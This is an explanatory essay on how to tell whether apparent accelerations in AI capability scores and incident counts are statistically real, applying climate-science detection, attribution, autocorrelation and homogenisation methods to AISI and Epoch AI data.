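# When an apparent trend in AI capabilities or incidents is statistically real

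## What it means to detect a trend and to attribute it

Trend detection is the part of statistics that separates a lasting change in a series of measurements from the ups and downs the series would show anyway. Climate scientists have worked on it for decades, because global temperature varies from year to year even without outside influence. They treat finding the cause of a change as a further question, called attribution. Both questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, governments and researchers track the abilities of models with test scores and composite indices, and count the incidents in which AI systems do harm. Most of these series are only a few years long, and the tests behind them keep changing. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that incidents are surging, depend on how reliable such series are as evidence.

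### Four claims in one sentence

In April 2026, the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its security minister, Dan Jarvis, published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to British business leaders. They wrote that the abilities of frontier AI models, the most capable ones of their day, were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They took the finding from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models.

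In context, the sentence combines four claims that sound like one: something measurable is rising, it is rising faster than before, a new generation of AI models is the cause, and the graph measures the danger that a business faces.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cybersecurity task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. This length has clearly grown, but it is less certain that the growth has sped up. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the second for models released since late 2024. The two estimates could differ because the rate changed, because the analysts added models, or because they moved the start of the window. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring, but the upper end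 of the scale rests on six tasks of eight hours or more.

AISI starts its faster trend with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That choice of date suggests that these models caused the speedup, but it does not test whether they did. The trend is also limited as evidence of danger, because the tasks are self-contained exercises, and AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

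### Detection, attribution and emergence

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues, defines detection as showing, by a stated statistical criterion, that the climate has changed, without giving a reason for the change. A change counts as detected if internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. Attribution means evaluating how much each of several causes contributed, and the IPCC's glossary requires it to include a formal assessment of confidence.

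*Watching the detections* (Gavin, 2022), a post on the climate scientists' site RealClimate, explains that detecting a change requires knowing only how the system behaves without the suspected effect. Attributing the change also requires knowing how the system behaves with the effect. In the ministers' letter, the claims about the rise and the speed-up are matters of detection, and the claim about the role of the new models is a matter of attribution. Whether task length stands for danger is a separate question about the validity of the measure, which trend analysis cannot answer.

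A failure to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. According to the IPCC's *What are Climate Change Detection and Attribution?* (2007), a change can go undetected because the response is small relative to the variability or because the metric is insensitive to it. Average global rainfall, for instance, barely changes under a warming that makes some latitudes wetter and others drier. Detection can also come late. Observed warming left the range of natural variation in the early 1980s, by Gavin's account, but simulations with and without human influence begin to diverge around 1920. Human influence had therefore been affecting temperature for some 60 years before anyone could have detected it from the temperature record alone.

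People often confuse detection with a third idea, emergence. A signal emerges when the change becomes larger than the usual amplitude of variation. Chen and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio above a threshold such as 1 or 2, and advise authors to state the threshold rather than just say that a signal has emerged.

With a long record, detection comes before emergence, because averaging reduces the uncertainty about the mean but not the spread of individual years. Suppose single years scatter around their average with a standard deviation σ. If the years are independent, the mean of 30 of them has a standard error of σ/√30, or about 0.18σ. A shift of about 0.36σ is then enough to detect a difference from a precisely known earlier mean, while emergence requires a shift of at least 1σ.

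Dessler, in *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?*, argued that a US Department of Energy panel had mistaken an IPCC table about emergence for one about attribution, and so had wrongly concluded that nobody can yet attribute changes in most kinds of extreme weather to human influence. Rice (2025) made the same point in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*. Pielke replied in *Bunk from the Brink* that Dessler does not understand the science. On definitions alone, the IPCC's text supports Dessler and Rice, because its threshold for emergence is based on the size of a change and its threshold for detection on how probable the change would be by chance alone.

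### Trend, noise and measurement error

In 2001 the IPCC's *Working Group I* described detection and attribution as a statistical "signal-in-noise" problem. The simplest model of such a problem is

observation = trend + noise + measurement error

or, for a straight-line trend,

y(t) = a + b·t + n(t) + e(t).

Here b is the slope, the rise per year. The noise n(t) is real variation around the trend, which arises because some models are better or worse than expected for their release date and because releases come at irregular intervals. The measurement error e(t) comes from the test, which may have few questions or may treat two models differently. For quantities that grow by doubling, analysts plot the logarithm, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. On that scale, doubling every 8 months gives a slope of 1.5 doublings a year, and doubling every 4 months gives a slope of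 3.

Take an invented index that truly rises by 10 points a year. Its noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 points and its measurement error one of 2.4, and because independent errors add as squares, the total scatter is σ = √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4 points. An analyst has nine quarterly readings, spanning two years. The standard error of the fitted slope, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

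SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 4 / √3.75 ≈ 2.1 points a year,

where tᵢ are the dates of the readings and t̄ is their average. If the fitted slope happens to be 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to about 14 (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, taking the scatter as known). Intervals built in this way contain the true slope in 95% of repeated histories. Zero is far outside, so the analyst has detected a rise. The formula supposes that the nine deviations are independent of one another; when neighbouring readings err in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger.

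Detecting an acceleration is much harder. The analyst now needs nine more readings after some date and must compare two slopes, each with its own error. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.07, or 2.9 points a year, so at the usual 5% level the slopes must differ by more than 5.7 points a year before the analyst declares a change. If the rate never changed, the analyst will still declare one in 5% of cases. That is a false alarm. If the rate did change and the analyst declares nothing, that is a missed detection. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding the miss, and it depends on the size of the change and the length of the record:

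| True growth after the date (10 points a year before it) | Chance of declaring a change, 9 readings on each side | Chance of declaring a change, 13 readings on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year (no change) | 5% | 5% |
| 15 points a year | 40% | 85% |
| 20 points a year | 93% | over 99% |

So even after two years of data, an analyst can miss a 50% acceleration more often than not on an index that is obviously rising. Low power also leads analysts to overestimate the accelerations they do detect. In the shorter record, the true change is 5 points a year, but the analyst announces an acceleration only when the estimated difference is above 5.7, so every correct announcement exaggerates the change.

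Here, a signal can also emerge before it is detected, a problem that climate scientists with long baselines seldom face. By the ninth reading after the change, the index is 10 points above its old path, two and a half times the scatter, so the signal has emerged by the definition above. But the analyst knows the old path only from nine earlier readings, and extending it to the latest date carries a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the analyst cannot be sure the gap is real.

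All these error rates hold only if somebody chose the date in advance, and usually nobody did. The IPCC calls this problem selection bias. People ask whether a drought has a human cause because the drought is already unusual, so the observations that prompted the question are a poor test of how unusual it is. Questions about acceleration in AI tend to arise in the same way. The ministers wrote their letter a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that AISI found much stronger at cyber offence than any it had assessed before.

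### A jump or a faster climb

A level shift and a slope change can both look like a speed-up. In a level shift, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate. In a slope change, the series grows at a new rate after the change, without a jump. Suppose the invented index either jumps by 10 points and keeps growing by 10 a year, or starts growing by 20 a year without a jump. The table shows the points gained since the change in each case, leaving out noise.

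| Time since the change | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 0 |
| 6 months | 15 | 10 |
| 1 year | 20 | 20 |
| 2 years | 30 | 40 |
| 3 years | 40 | 60 |

After a year the totals are identical, and anyone who compares only the start and end of that year will report that growth has doubled. At six months the histories differ by 5 points, barely more than the scatter of a single reading. The difference between them matters a great deal for forecasting, however, because only the slope change keeps widening the gap with the old trend.

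The choice of fitted curve can inadvertently make a jump look like a change in slope. If the analyst holds the old line fixed and makes the new one start where it ended, the fit cannot include a jump. Two years of quarterly readings after a pure level shift then give a fitted slope of about 17 points a year, so the series appears to have accelerated by a factor of 1.7 even though its rate never changed.

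Officials have made both kinds of claim about AI. The British ministers' doubling times describe a slope change. The title of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) describes a level shift, if "step change" is meant literally. When Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came in well above the earlier trend in AISI's data, AISI wrote that they might be an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

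### The series in question

Five kinds of AI data carry most of the public claims.

- **Benchmark scores.** A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Since no model can pass 100%, the curve has to flatten near the top however fast the models improve.
- **The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).** The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, so that a series can continue after individual benchmarks have become too easy. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks.
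- **Time horizons.** A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is estimated to complete with 50% probability. The non-profit METR estimates it for software work; AISI's cyber series is a variant with a stricter 80% threshold.
- **Training compute.** This is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. It measures an input and says nothing directly about ability, but that makes it a candidate cause: Ho and colleagues found that capability grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
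- **Incident counts.** These are numbers of reported events in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. They scatter even when the underlying rate is constant, and they rise when more people use AI or when more people report what they see.

### Where the comparison with climate is weak

Climate scientists can compare recent decades with 1850–1900, when thermometer records existed and human influence was still small. AI has no such period, because its data series begin with progress already under way. The useful null hypothesis is therefore that growth continues at its old rate, rather than that there is no trend, and the analyst has to estimate that rate from the same short series.

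The noise is harder to estimate. Even the thermometer record is too short to show precisely how far temperature drifts by itself over decades, so climate scientists estimate this from control runs, which are long simulations without outside influences. In *Robust detection of forced warming*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) compared the observed warming of 0.76°C between 1980 and 2019 with the 40-year trends that arise by chance in such runs. The warming was at least five times the standard deviation of chance trends in climate models with low variability, but only about twice that in some with high variability. They then built a detection method that still worked when they doubled the decadal variability. Nobody can do the equivalent for AI. No physical theory explains why one model lands above the trend and another below, and nobody can rerun 2024 a hundred times with the same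 money and hardware to see how widely the record scores would vary.

Developers also aim to do well on prominent benchmarks and may train their models for them. Ho and colleagues saw hints of specialisation when they compared actual scores with those their index predicted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than expected on one that involves images. A rise in test scores can therefore reflect a change in what companies work on as well as a general gain.

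The IPCC noted that unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments on the climate system, which are impossible. AI developers have an advantage here because they can train two models that differ in only one way and compare them, although seldom at the scale of the largest systems.

### Has anyone done this for AI?

No detection-and-attribution framework for AI appears to have been published under that name as of December 2026. The closest thing to a detection test is a procedure by Ho and colleagues. They fit a line with one bend to the scores of record-setting models, estimate the date of the bend from the data, and flag an acceleration when the later slope exceeds a set multiple of the earlier one. In simulated data with moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. It also falsely flagged an acceleration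 in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. On real data, it placed the bend in April 2024 and found that the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2.

With error rates like these, an alarm is a reason to look closer, but it is not detection in the IPCC's sense, which requires that chance be an unlikely explanation. Ho and colleagues present the procedure as a monitoring aid, call it ad hoc, and recommend that others consult the literature on time series and sequential testing.

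Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, come closer to attribution. They found roughly constant exponential growth over long periods in patents, publications, benchmarks and an index built from them. Patents and publications double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference by the contribution of human researchers, which they argue is also crucial to progress. They describe steady growth but don't test for a change in its rate. Applying the IPCC's terms to AI time series therefore means borrowing a method from another field, and each step needs its own justification.

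## Autocorrelation and the number of independent observations

The standard error of 2.1 points a year for the invented index was calculated as if the quarterly readings deviated from the trend line independently of each other. In real series, deviations are seldom independent, so neighbouring values carry some of the same information. A warm month tends to follow a warm month because the ocean holds heat. When an AI model scores above the trend, its successor often does too, because developers reuse data, methods and sometimes the trained model itself.

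### How many observations a series is worth

First-order autocorrelation, written φ, is the correlation between one deviation from the trend and the next. In the simplest model, each deviation keeps a fraction φ of the one before and adds a fresh random shock ε:

N(t) = φ·N(t−1) + ε(t).

If φ is 0.8, an index that is 5 points above its trend this month will on average be 4 points above it next month and 3.2 points above it the month after. Deviations k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ.

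The effective sample size follows from the variance of an average. For n independent readings with standard deviation σ, that variance is σ²/n. For correlated readings, each pair also adds its covariance, and n − k pairs lie k steps apart, so

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2·Σ(1 − k/n)·φᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

In a long series the term k/n hardly matters. The sum of φᵏ approaches φ/(1 − φ), and the bracket becomes (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The number of independent readings that would give the same variance is therefore

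n_eff = n · (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

Two years of monthly values with φ = 0.8 carry about as much information about the mean as 24 × 0.2/1.8, or about 2.7, independent values. (This formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact sum for 24 values gives 3.3.) An analyst who treats the 24 values as independent understates the standard error of the mean by a factor of almost three. Measuring the same series weekly doesn't help, because the 104 values would have a φ of about 0.95 between neighbours, and the formula again gives about 2.7.

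### How long detection takes

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out what this means for people who plan ozone and ultraviolet monitoring stations. Their formula gives the number of years of monthly data needed to detect a trend:

n* = [(3.3·σ/|ω|) · √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3).

Here ω is the true trend per year, and σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise in the same units. With 12 readings a year for n years, the sum of squared distances from the middle date is close to n³, so the standard error of the slope is σ/n^(3/2) if the noise is independent. Autocorrelation multiplies this standard error by the square root in the formula. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as detected when the estimate is more than 2 standard errors from zero. An estimate falls more than 1.3 standard errors short of the true trend in 10%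 of cases, so a true trend of 3.3 standard errors gives a 90% chance of detection. Solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year with monthly noise of 3 points. If the autocorrelation φ is 0, detecting the trend takes (3.3 × 3/14)^(2/3), or about 0.8 years. If φ is 0.8, the factor √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) rises from 1 to 3, and detection takes about 1.7 years.

The second figure is too pessimistic for such a short record. The exact variance in the paper's appendix gives a wait of just over a year if φ is known. In practice φ has to be estimated, which requires a much longer record than estimating σ. Weatherhead and colleagues also give an interval for this uncertainty. If the estimate of 0.8 comes from 24 months of data, the 1.7 years could be anything from 0.7 to 3.7. Estimates of φ from short series also tend to be too low, because a fitted trend line absorbs some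 of the slow swings.

These waiting times are for detecting any rise in the index. Weatherhead and colleagues did not cover acceleration, but their exact variance formula extends to it if the noise before the breakpoint is unrelated to the noise after it. To have the same 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 14 to 28 points a year, an analyst would need about 12 months of data on each side of the breakpoint if φ = 0, and 17 or 18 if φ = 0.8. For a rise from 14 to 21 points a year, the figures are 19 and 32 months.

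All this is only a guide for AI, because releases are irregular. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the gaps between record-setting reasoning models range from 16 to 104 days. A monthly φ of 0.8 means a correlation of 0.89 across the shortest gap and 0.47 across the longest. A developer can also hold back a disappointing model, which makes release dates depend on the scores.

### Long memory and random walks

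With φ = 0.8, autocorrelation fades quickly, to 0.005 after 24 steps. In some series it fades much more slowly, and then even a correction for φ does not fully account for it.

The extreme case is a random walk, in which φ = 1. Each value is the last one plus a new shock, and nothing pulls the series back toward a line. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the series will typically be √24, or about 4.9, away from its start after 24 steps. If an analyst fits a straight line to 24 such values, the standard deviation of the slope across random walks is nearly six times the standard error that the usual formula gives. The analyst would find a significant trend in roughly seven cases out of ten, although the series has no underlying trend.

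A series with long memory lies in between. It returns to its mean, but the correlation between its values declines as a power of the time separating them rather than exponentially. A parameter d between 0 and 0.5 measures the strength of the memory, and with d = 0.4 the correlation after 24 steps is still about 0.36. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated series of this kind without any trend and applied the usual tests at the 5% level. With d around 0.35, a value within the range reported for river flows, the ordinary test found a significant trend about half the time. A test that allowed for φ did better, but at d = 0.4 its false-alarm rate was still five times the intended 5%.

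They then analyzed northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. The estimated warming was nearly the same under every noise model, between 0.0045 and 0.0053°C a year. But the probability of seeing such a trend by chance rose from about 2 in 10²⁷ with independent noise to 5 in 10¹¹ with first-order autocorrelation, and then to 7% with both long and short memory. Cohn and Lins did not dispute that the planet had warmed, but they suggested that natural dynamics might be the reason, and that statistical significance may mean little for poorly understood systems.

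The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad, writing on RealClimate as rasmus (2005), made two objections in *Naturally trendy?*. His physical objection was that a warmer planet holds and radiates more energy, which has to come from somewhere, and that a temperature that wandered like a random walk would have made past climate far less stable than it was. He also objected that the test is circular, because Cohn and Lins estimated the memory of the climate from a record that already contained the warming, so their description of the noise included part of the trend they were testing. Benestad wanted to estimate the noise from control runs of climate models instead. Most attribution studies do this, as Imbers, Lopez and colleagues (2013) explain, partly because human influence has already affected the thermometer record.

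The hydrologist Koutsoyiannis (2005) took the other side in *Two comments on “Naturally trendy?” by Rasmus E. Benestad on Real Climate*, maintaining that standard climatic statistics are incorrect. Gavin Schmidt of RealClimate, in a comment quoted in Climate Audit's *More on realclimate on Cohn and Lins* (2005), objected to Cohn and Lins's conclusions but not to their methodology. That distinction seems right, because their calculation shows that a significance level is only as reliable as the noise model behind it, but not that long memory caused the warming. The physical argument is stronger on the question of cause.

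AI has no equivalent of the Earth's energy budget to help settle whether a series follows a trend or a random walk. If anything, a random walk around a steady drift is more plausible for AI than for temperature, because developers build on what already works and a lucky discovery can raise the level permanently. As with temperature, the estimated persistence of the noise also depends on which trend the analyst fits. If progress sped up in 2024 and the analyst fits one straight line through the whole period, the deviations will form long runs above and below the line and look like persistent noise. If the analyst fits a line with a bend, those runs become part of the trend. Economists know this problem well. In *The Mysteries of Trend*, Phillips (2010) quoted the saying "No one understands trends. Everyone sees them in data" and remarked that theory gives researchers little guidance on where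 trends come from.

### The same records under two noise models

Epoch AI's table shows how much this matters. It lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and 10 non-reasoning models that set a record among non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by 14 points a year for the first group and 6 for the second. The standard errors below come from two fits to the published scores, not from Epoch AI. The first fit assumes independent noise around a straight line. The second assumes a random walk with drift, in which only the first and last scores determine the rate.

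| | Independent noise | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, points a year | 14.2 ± 0.6 | 14.9 ± 3.5 |
| Non-reasoning models, points a year | 6.4 ± 1.2 | 5.8 ± 2.5 |
| Difference, in standard errors | 5.9 | 2.1 |

Under both models, the index has clearly risen since September 2024. The evidence for acceleration is overwhelming under one model and borderline under the other, and allowing for the fact that people chose the dividing line after seeing the data would weaken it.

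It is unclear from the scores which noise model is right. Successive deviations of the reasoning models from their line have a correlation of only 0.03, which favours independence. But with 13 points the sampling error of that correlation is nearly 0.3, and fitting the line has removed some of the slow variation in the scores, so a φ of 0.5 would be hard to rule out.

### Why AI scores depend on one another

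Models of one family share training data, methods and often weights, so they tend to fall on the same side of the trend. If n models fall into families of m, and deviations from the trend have a correlation of ρ within a family, the standard formula for grouped data makes them equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ) independent models. Twelve models in four families of three, with ρ = 0.7, are equivalent to five independent models. Ten of the 13 reasoning records belong to OpenAI, and some are barely separate models. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45.

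A result can depend on what counts as one observation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a factor analysis of benchmark scores, tested how far the main factor's share of the common variance would fall after the scores were adjusted for release date. The threshold, set in advance, was a fall of 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points when the units were 96 model configurations, which missed the threshold, and by 24.1 points when they were 89 base models, which passed it.

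Having many test questions can similarly inflate the apparent number of observations. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, uses about 9,240 question-model pairs in one part of its analysis. That is enough to score each model precisely, but the comparison across models still has only 28 observations, one per model.

Shared instruments are another source of dependence. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a selection of evidence on AI progress and traced 52 of its 71 substantive quantitative results to a single measurement programme. An error in that programme would affect most of the evidence. Shared errors are hard to see because they move neighbouring scores together, which tilts the trend line without adding scatter around it. The 13 reasoning records scatter by about 1.2 points around their line, while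 Epoch AI's intervals for the individual scores imply errors of about 1.4 points. If those errors were independent, the scatter should be at least about 1.4 points. Part of the shortfall may come from keeping only records, which excludes low scores.

Dependence between observations sometimes improves precision. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models' time horizons are somewhat more precise than the absolute values, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Errors common to all models cancel in a comparison, but an error in the estimated length of the longest tasks does not, because those tasks mainly affect the newest models. METR warns that such an error could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

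### What keeping only the records does

A frontier series tracks the best score so far, so it can't fall even if newer models are worse. Suppose developers release 24 equally good models one after another, and their scores differ only by chance. The kth model sets a record with probability 1/k, so the models set about 3.8 records on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/24), and a plot of only those records appears to show steady progress.

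Records also tend to overstate ability. A model sets a record when its true ability plus measurement error exceeds every earlier score, so the errors of record-holders tend to be positive. Among 10 equally able models, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true ability, and among 100 it is 2.51 above. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a record-holder in April 2026, implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If GPT-5.5 Pro were the top scorer among 10 equally able models with errors of that size, its score would overstate its ability by an average of 2.8 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate.

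The excess distorts the slope only if it changes, for example because more companies compete at the frontier or a benchmark becomes noisier. Going from 10 close rivals to 20 would raise the excess by about 0.6 points in total, far too little to explain a difference of 8 points a year.

A single extreme record at the start of a short series can have a much larger effect. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no non-reasoning model beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 in February 2024. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scored only 121.9. Without the March model, a line through the other nine non-reasoning records rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the ratio of the reasoning models' slope to the non-reasoning models' slope drops from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4 may really have been a year ahead of other models, in which case the slow progress that followed was real, or its score may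 have been partly luck, which would make the later acceleration partly an illusion. The interval for its score, 120.8 to 130.1, is consistent with either explanation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways, one of which turns the records into a daily series by carrying the best score forward until a new model beats it. The 13 reasoning records become 636 daily values. Treating these values as independent would shrink the standard error about sevenfold, even though they add no new information. Epoch AI does not treat them as independent. To check how stable its rankings of curves are, it drops whole blocks of consecutive days, a tenth of the series at a time, and it describes this procedure as approximate, not a formal test.

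### Remedies and their limits

The simplest correction is to keep the fitted line and enlarge its standard error. The analyst can multiply it by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), where φ is the correlation between successive residuals, or use an autocorrelation-robust method such as Newey–West, which adds up the estimated covariances between residuals up to a chosen distance and gives less weight to distant pairs. These methods work well with hundreds of observations, but with 10 or 20 they usually correct too little, because the residuals understate the autocorrelation. They also account only for correlation between observations close together in time, so they can miss the correlation between two models of the same family when three rival models were released between them.

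The cluster bootstrap accounts for model families by drawing whole families at random with replacement, instead of single models. The analyst refits the trend to each draw and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. METR (2026) does this with about 230 tasks in about 80 families, drawing families first, then tasks, then attempts. But it resamples separately for each model, so the resulting intervals describe single models and leave out the errors that models share.

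Eighty families are enough for this, but three groups are too few. If the groups are the developers of the 13 reasoning records, there are only 27 possible draws, and 8 of them contain no OpenAI model and so fit a trend to just the three records of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Is Capability a Liability?* uses exact permutation tests within model lineages, where small samples also limit what can be detected. When such a test checks whether the scores of N models rise or fall with another quantity, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/N!. For four models this is 0.083, so even a perfect pattern is not significant at the 5% level.

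Using all major releases instead of only the record-setting ones removes most of the selection. Epoch AI's version includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. Such a series can fall, and it includes evidence that a frontier series omits. In July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both just short of the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Neither set a record, but both scores help show how fast the frontier was moving. This approach requires judging which releases are major, and it addresses a slightly different question, since the average flagship may speed up when the best one does not. It also does not reduce the correlation between models in the same family.

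Simulation can account for all these effects at once. The analyst fits a constant growth rate to all major releases and estimates how widely models scatter around it and how closely model families move together. The analyst then simulates thousands of histories with no acceleration, using the real release dates, adds measurement error to every score, and keeps only the record-setting scores. Running the same test on each simulated history as on the real one shows how often chance alone produces a slope ratio as large as the observed one. Ho and colleagues did part of this when they used simulations to count false alarms.

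The result still depends on the simulation's scatter and φ, which come from the same few models whose acceleration is in question, so Benestad's objection to Cohn and Lins applies here too. A sound analysis would therefore repeat the simulation with φ at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and with a random walk, and report how the false-alarm rate changes. If the acceleration is significant only when φ is close to 0, the finding depends on assuming that successive models are independent.

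## How capability scores are built, and how changes in measurement create trends

The noise models above assume that a score means the same thing from one year to the next. This is often untrue of temperature records. When a weather station moves from a town centre to an airfield, or an electronic sensor replaces a glass thermometer, the readings can drop by half a degree even though the climate has not changed. A trend line fitted to those readings will include the drop as if the climate had cooled. AI scores have the same problem because evaluators replace and repair their tests every few months.

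### False steps in temperature records

Climatologists find false steps in a station's record by comparing it with the records of neighbouring stations, a procedure called homogenisation. Neighbouring stations share most of their weather, so subtracting one record from another removes the shared variation and leaves the step.

Suppose yearly temperatures at two neighbouring stations each have a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of only 0.8 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.36°C. Now suppose one station moves, and the move shifts its readings by 0.5°C. With ten years of data on each side of the move, that shift is 1.4 standard errors in the station's own record, which is easy to miss, and 3.1 in the difference. Comparing several neighbours shows which station moved, because the shift appears in every pair that includes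 it. The analyst then adjusts the earlier part of that station's record by the size of the shift.

The method fails when the whole network changes together, because no unaffected neighbour remains. This nearly happened with ocean data. Ships once took most measurements of sea-surface temperature, but over recent decades buoys have supplied a growing share, and buoys read about 0.12°C cooler than ships. If buoys replace half the ship readings over 15 years, the measured average falls by 0.04°C a decade even if the ocean's temperature stays constant.

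That is as large as the trend then in dispute. From 1998 to 2012, global warming seemed to have almost paused, at 0.039°C a decade. In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration corrected for the buoys and for changes in how ships measure temperature, which raised the estimate to 0.086°C. For 2000–2014 they found 0.116°C a decade, about the same as in the second half of the twentieth century. In 2017, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked the correction against separate records from buoys, satellites and diving floats, each from a single type of instrument, and all three supported it. Even with the artefact removed, John Fyfe and colleagues maintained that warming had been slower than in the preceding decades, and the choice of comparison period remained open to argument.

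Nobody appears to have applied homogenisation to AI scores under that name, but the same idea applies, with models in place of stations. If evaluators run the same models on the old test and the new one, the differences in scores measure the effect of changing the test. A constant difference shifts the level of the trend, while one that grows with the models' release dates changes its slope.

### From test answers to the ECI

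The ECI rests on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The slope a, called discrimination, determines how quickly the probability changes around that point.

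Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question, using the model's score in place of the probability of a correct answer. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so a rising trend is not built in. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from independent leaderboards or developers' reports. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for effects such as guessing.

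Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so the method depends on models that link them. Turning the formula round gives a model's distance from a benchmark:

θ − b = ln(p/(1 − p))/a, where p is the score.

In this example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the first, an old model scores 50% and a middle model scores 73%, which puts the middle model 10 points ahead on the capability scale. On the second, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 50%, which puts the new model 10 points ahead of the middle one. The new model is therefore 20 points above the old one, although the old and new models have no test in common.

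An error in the link affects every score that depends on it. If the middle model had scored 80% on the first benchmark because some questions had leaked, the new model would come out 24 points above the old one, and so would every other model of the same ability tested only on the second benchmark. This would create a false step in the trend, like the one caused by a station move. In practice, many models link each pair of benchmarks, which reduces the effect of individual errors but not of errors that the linking models share.

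Epoch AI estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The first version of the index used least squares. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Bayesian model replaced least squares in November 2026, mainly to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for every quantity and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. Epoch AI reports each AI model's average with a 90% interval.

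### Why past scores move

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

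Because of this choice, the index rises by 20 points, or 17.7 a year, between the two anchor models' releases in June 2024 and August 2025, in every version and whatever the data. Points a year at other times therefore measure speed relative to the speed between those releases. If a refit brings the two anchors 10% closer together on the underlying scale and changes nothing else, a model at 160 moves to 163.3. This stretching changes all slopes by the same factor, so it can't create an acceleration.

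Uneven changes can create trends. Epoch AI fits the whole data set at once, and it says a new model or benchmark can therefore move the scores of models whose results have not changed. The table compares an early version of the index, fitted to 147 models, with the one Epoch AI used in September 2026. Where the early version lists several settings of a model, the table uses the best.

| Model and release date | Early version | September 2026 | Change |
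|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 126.7 | 126.5 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) | 0 |
| o1, December 2024 | 140.8 | 142.7 | +1.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
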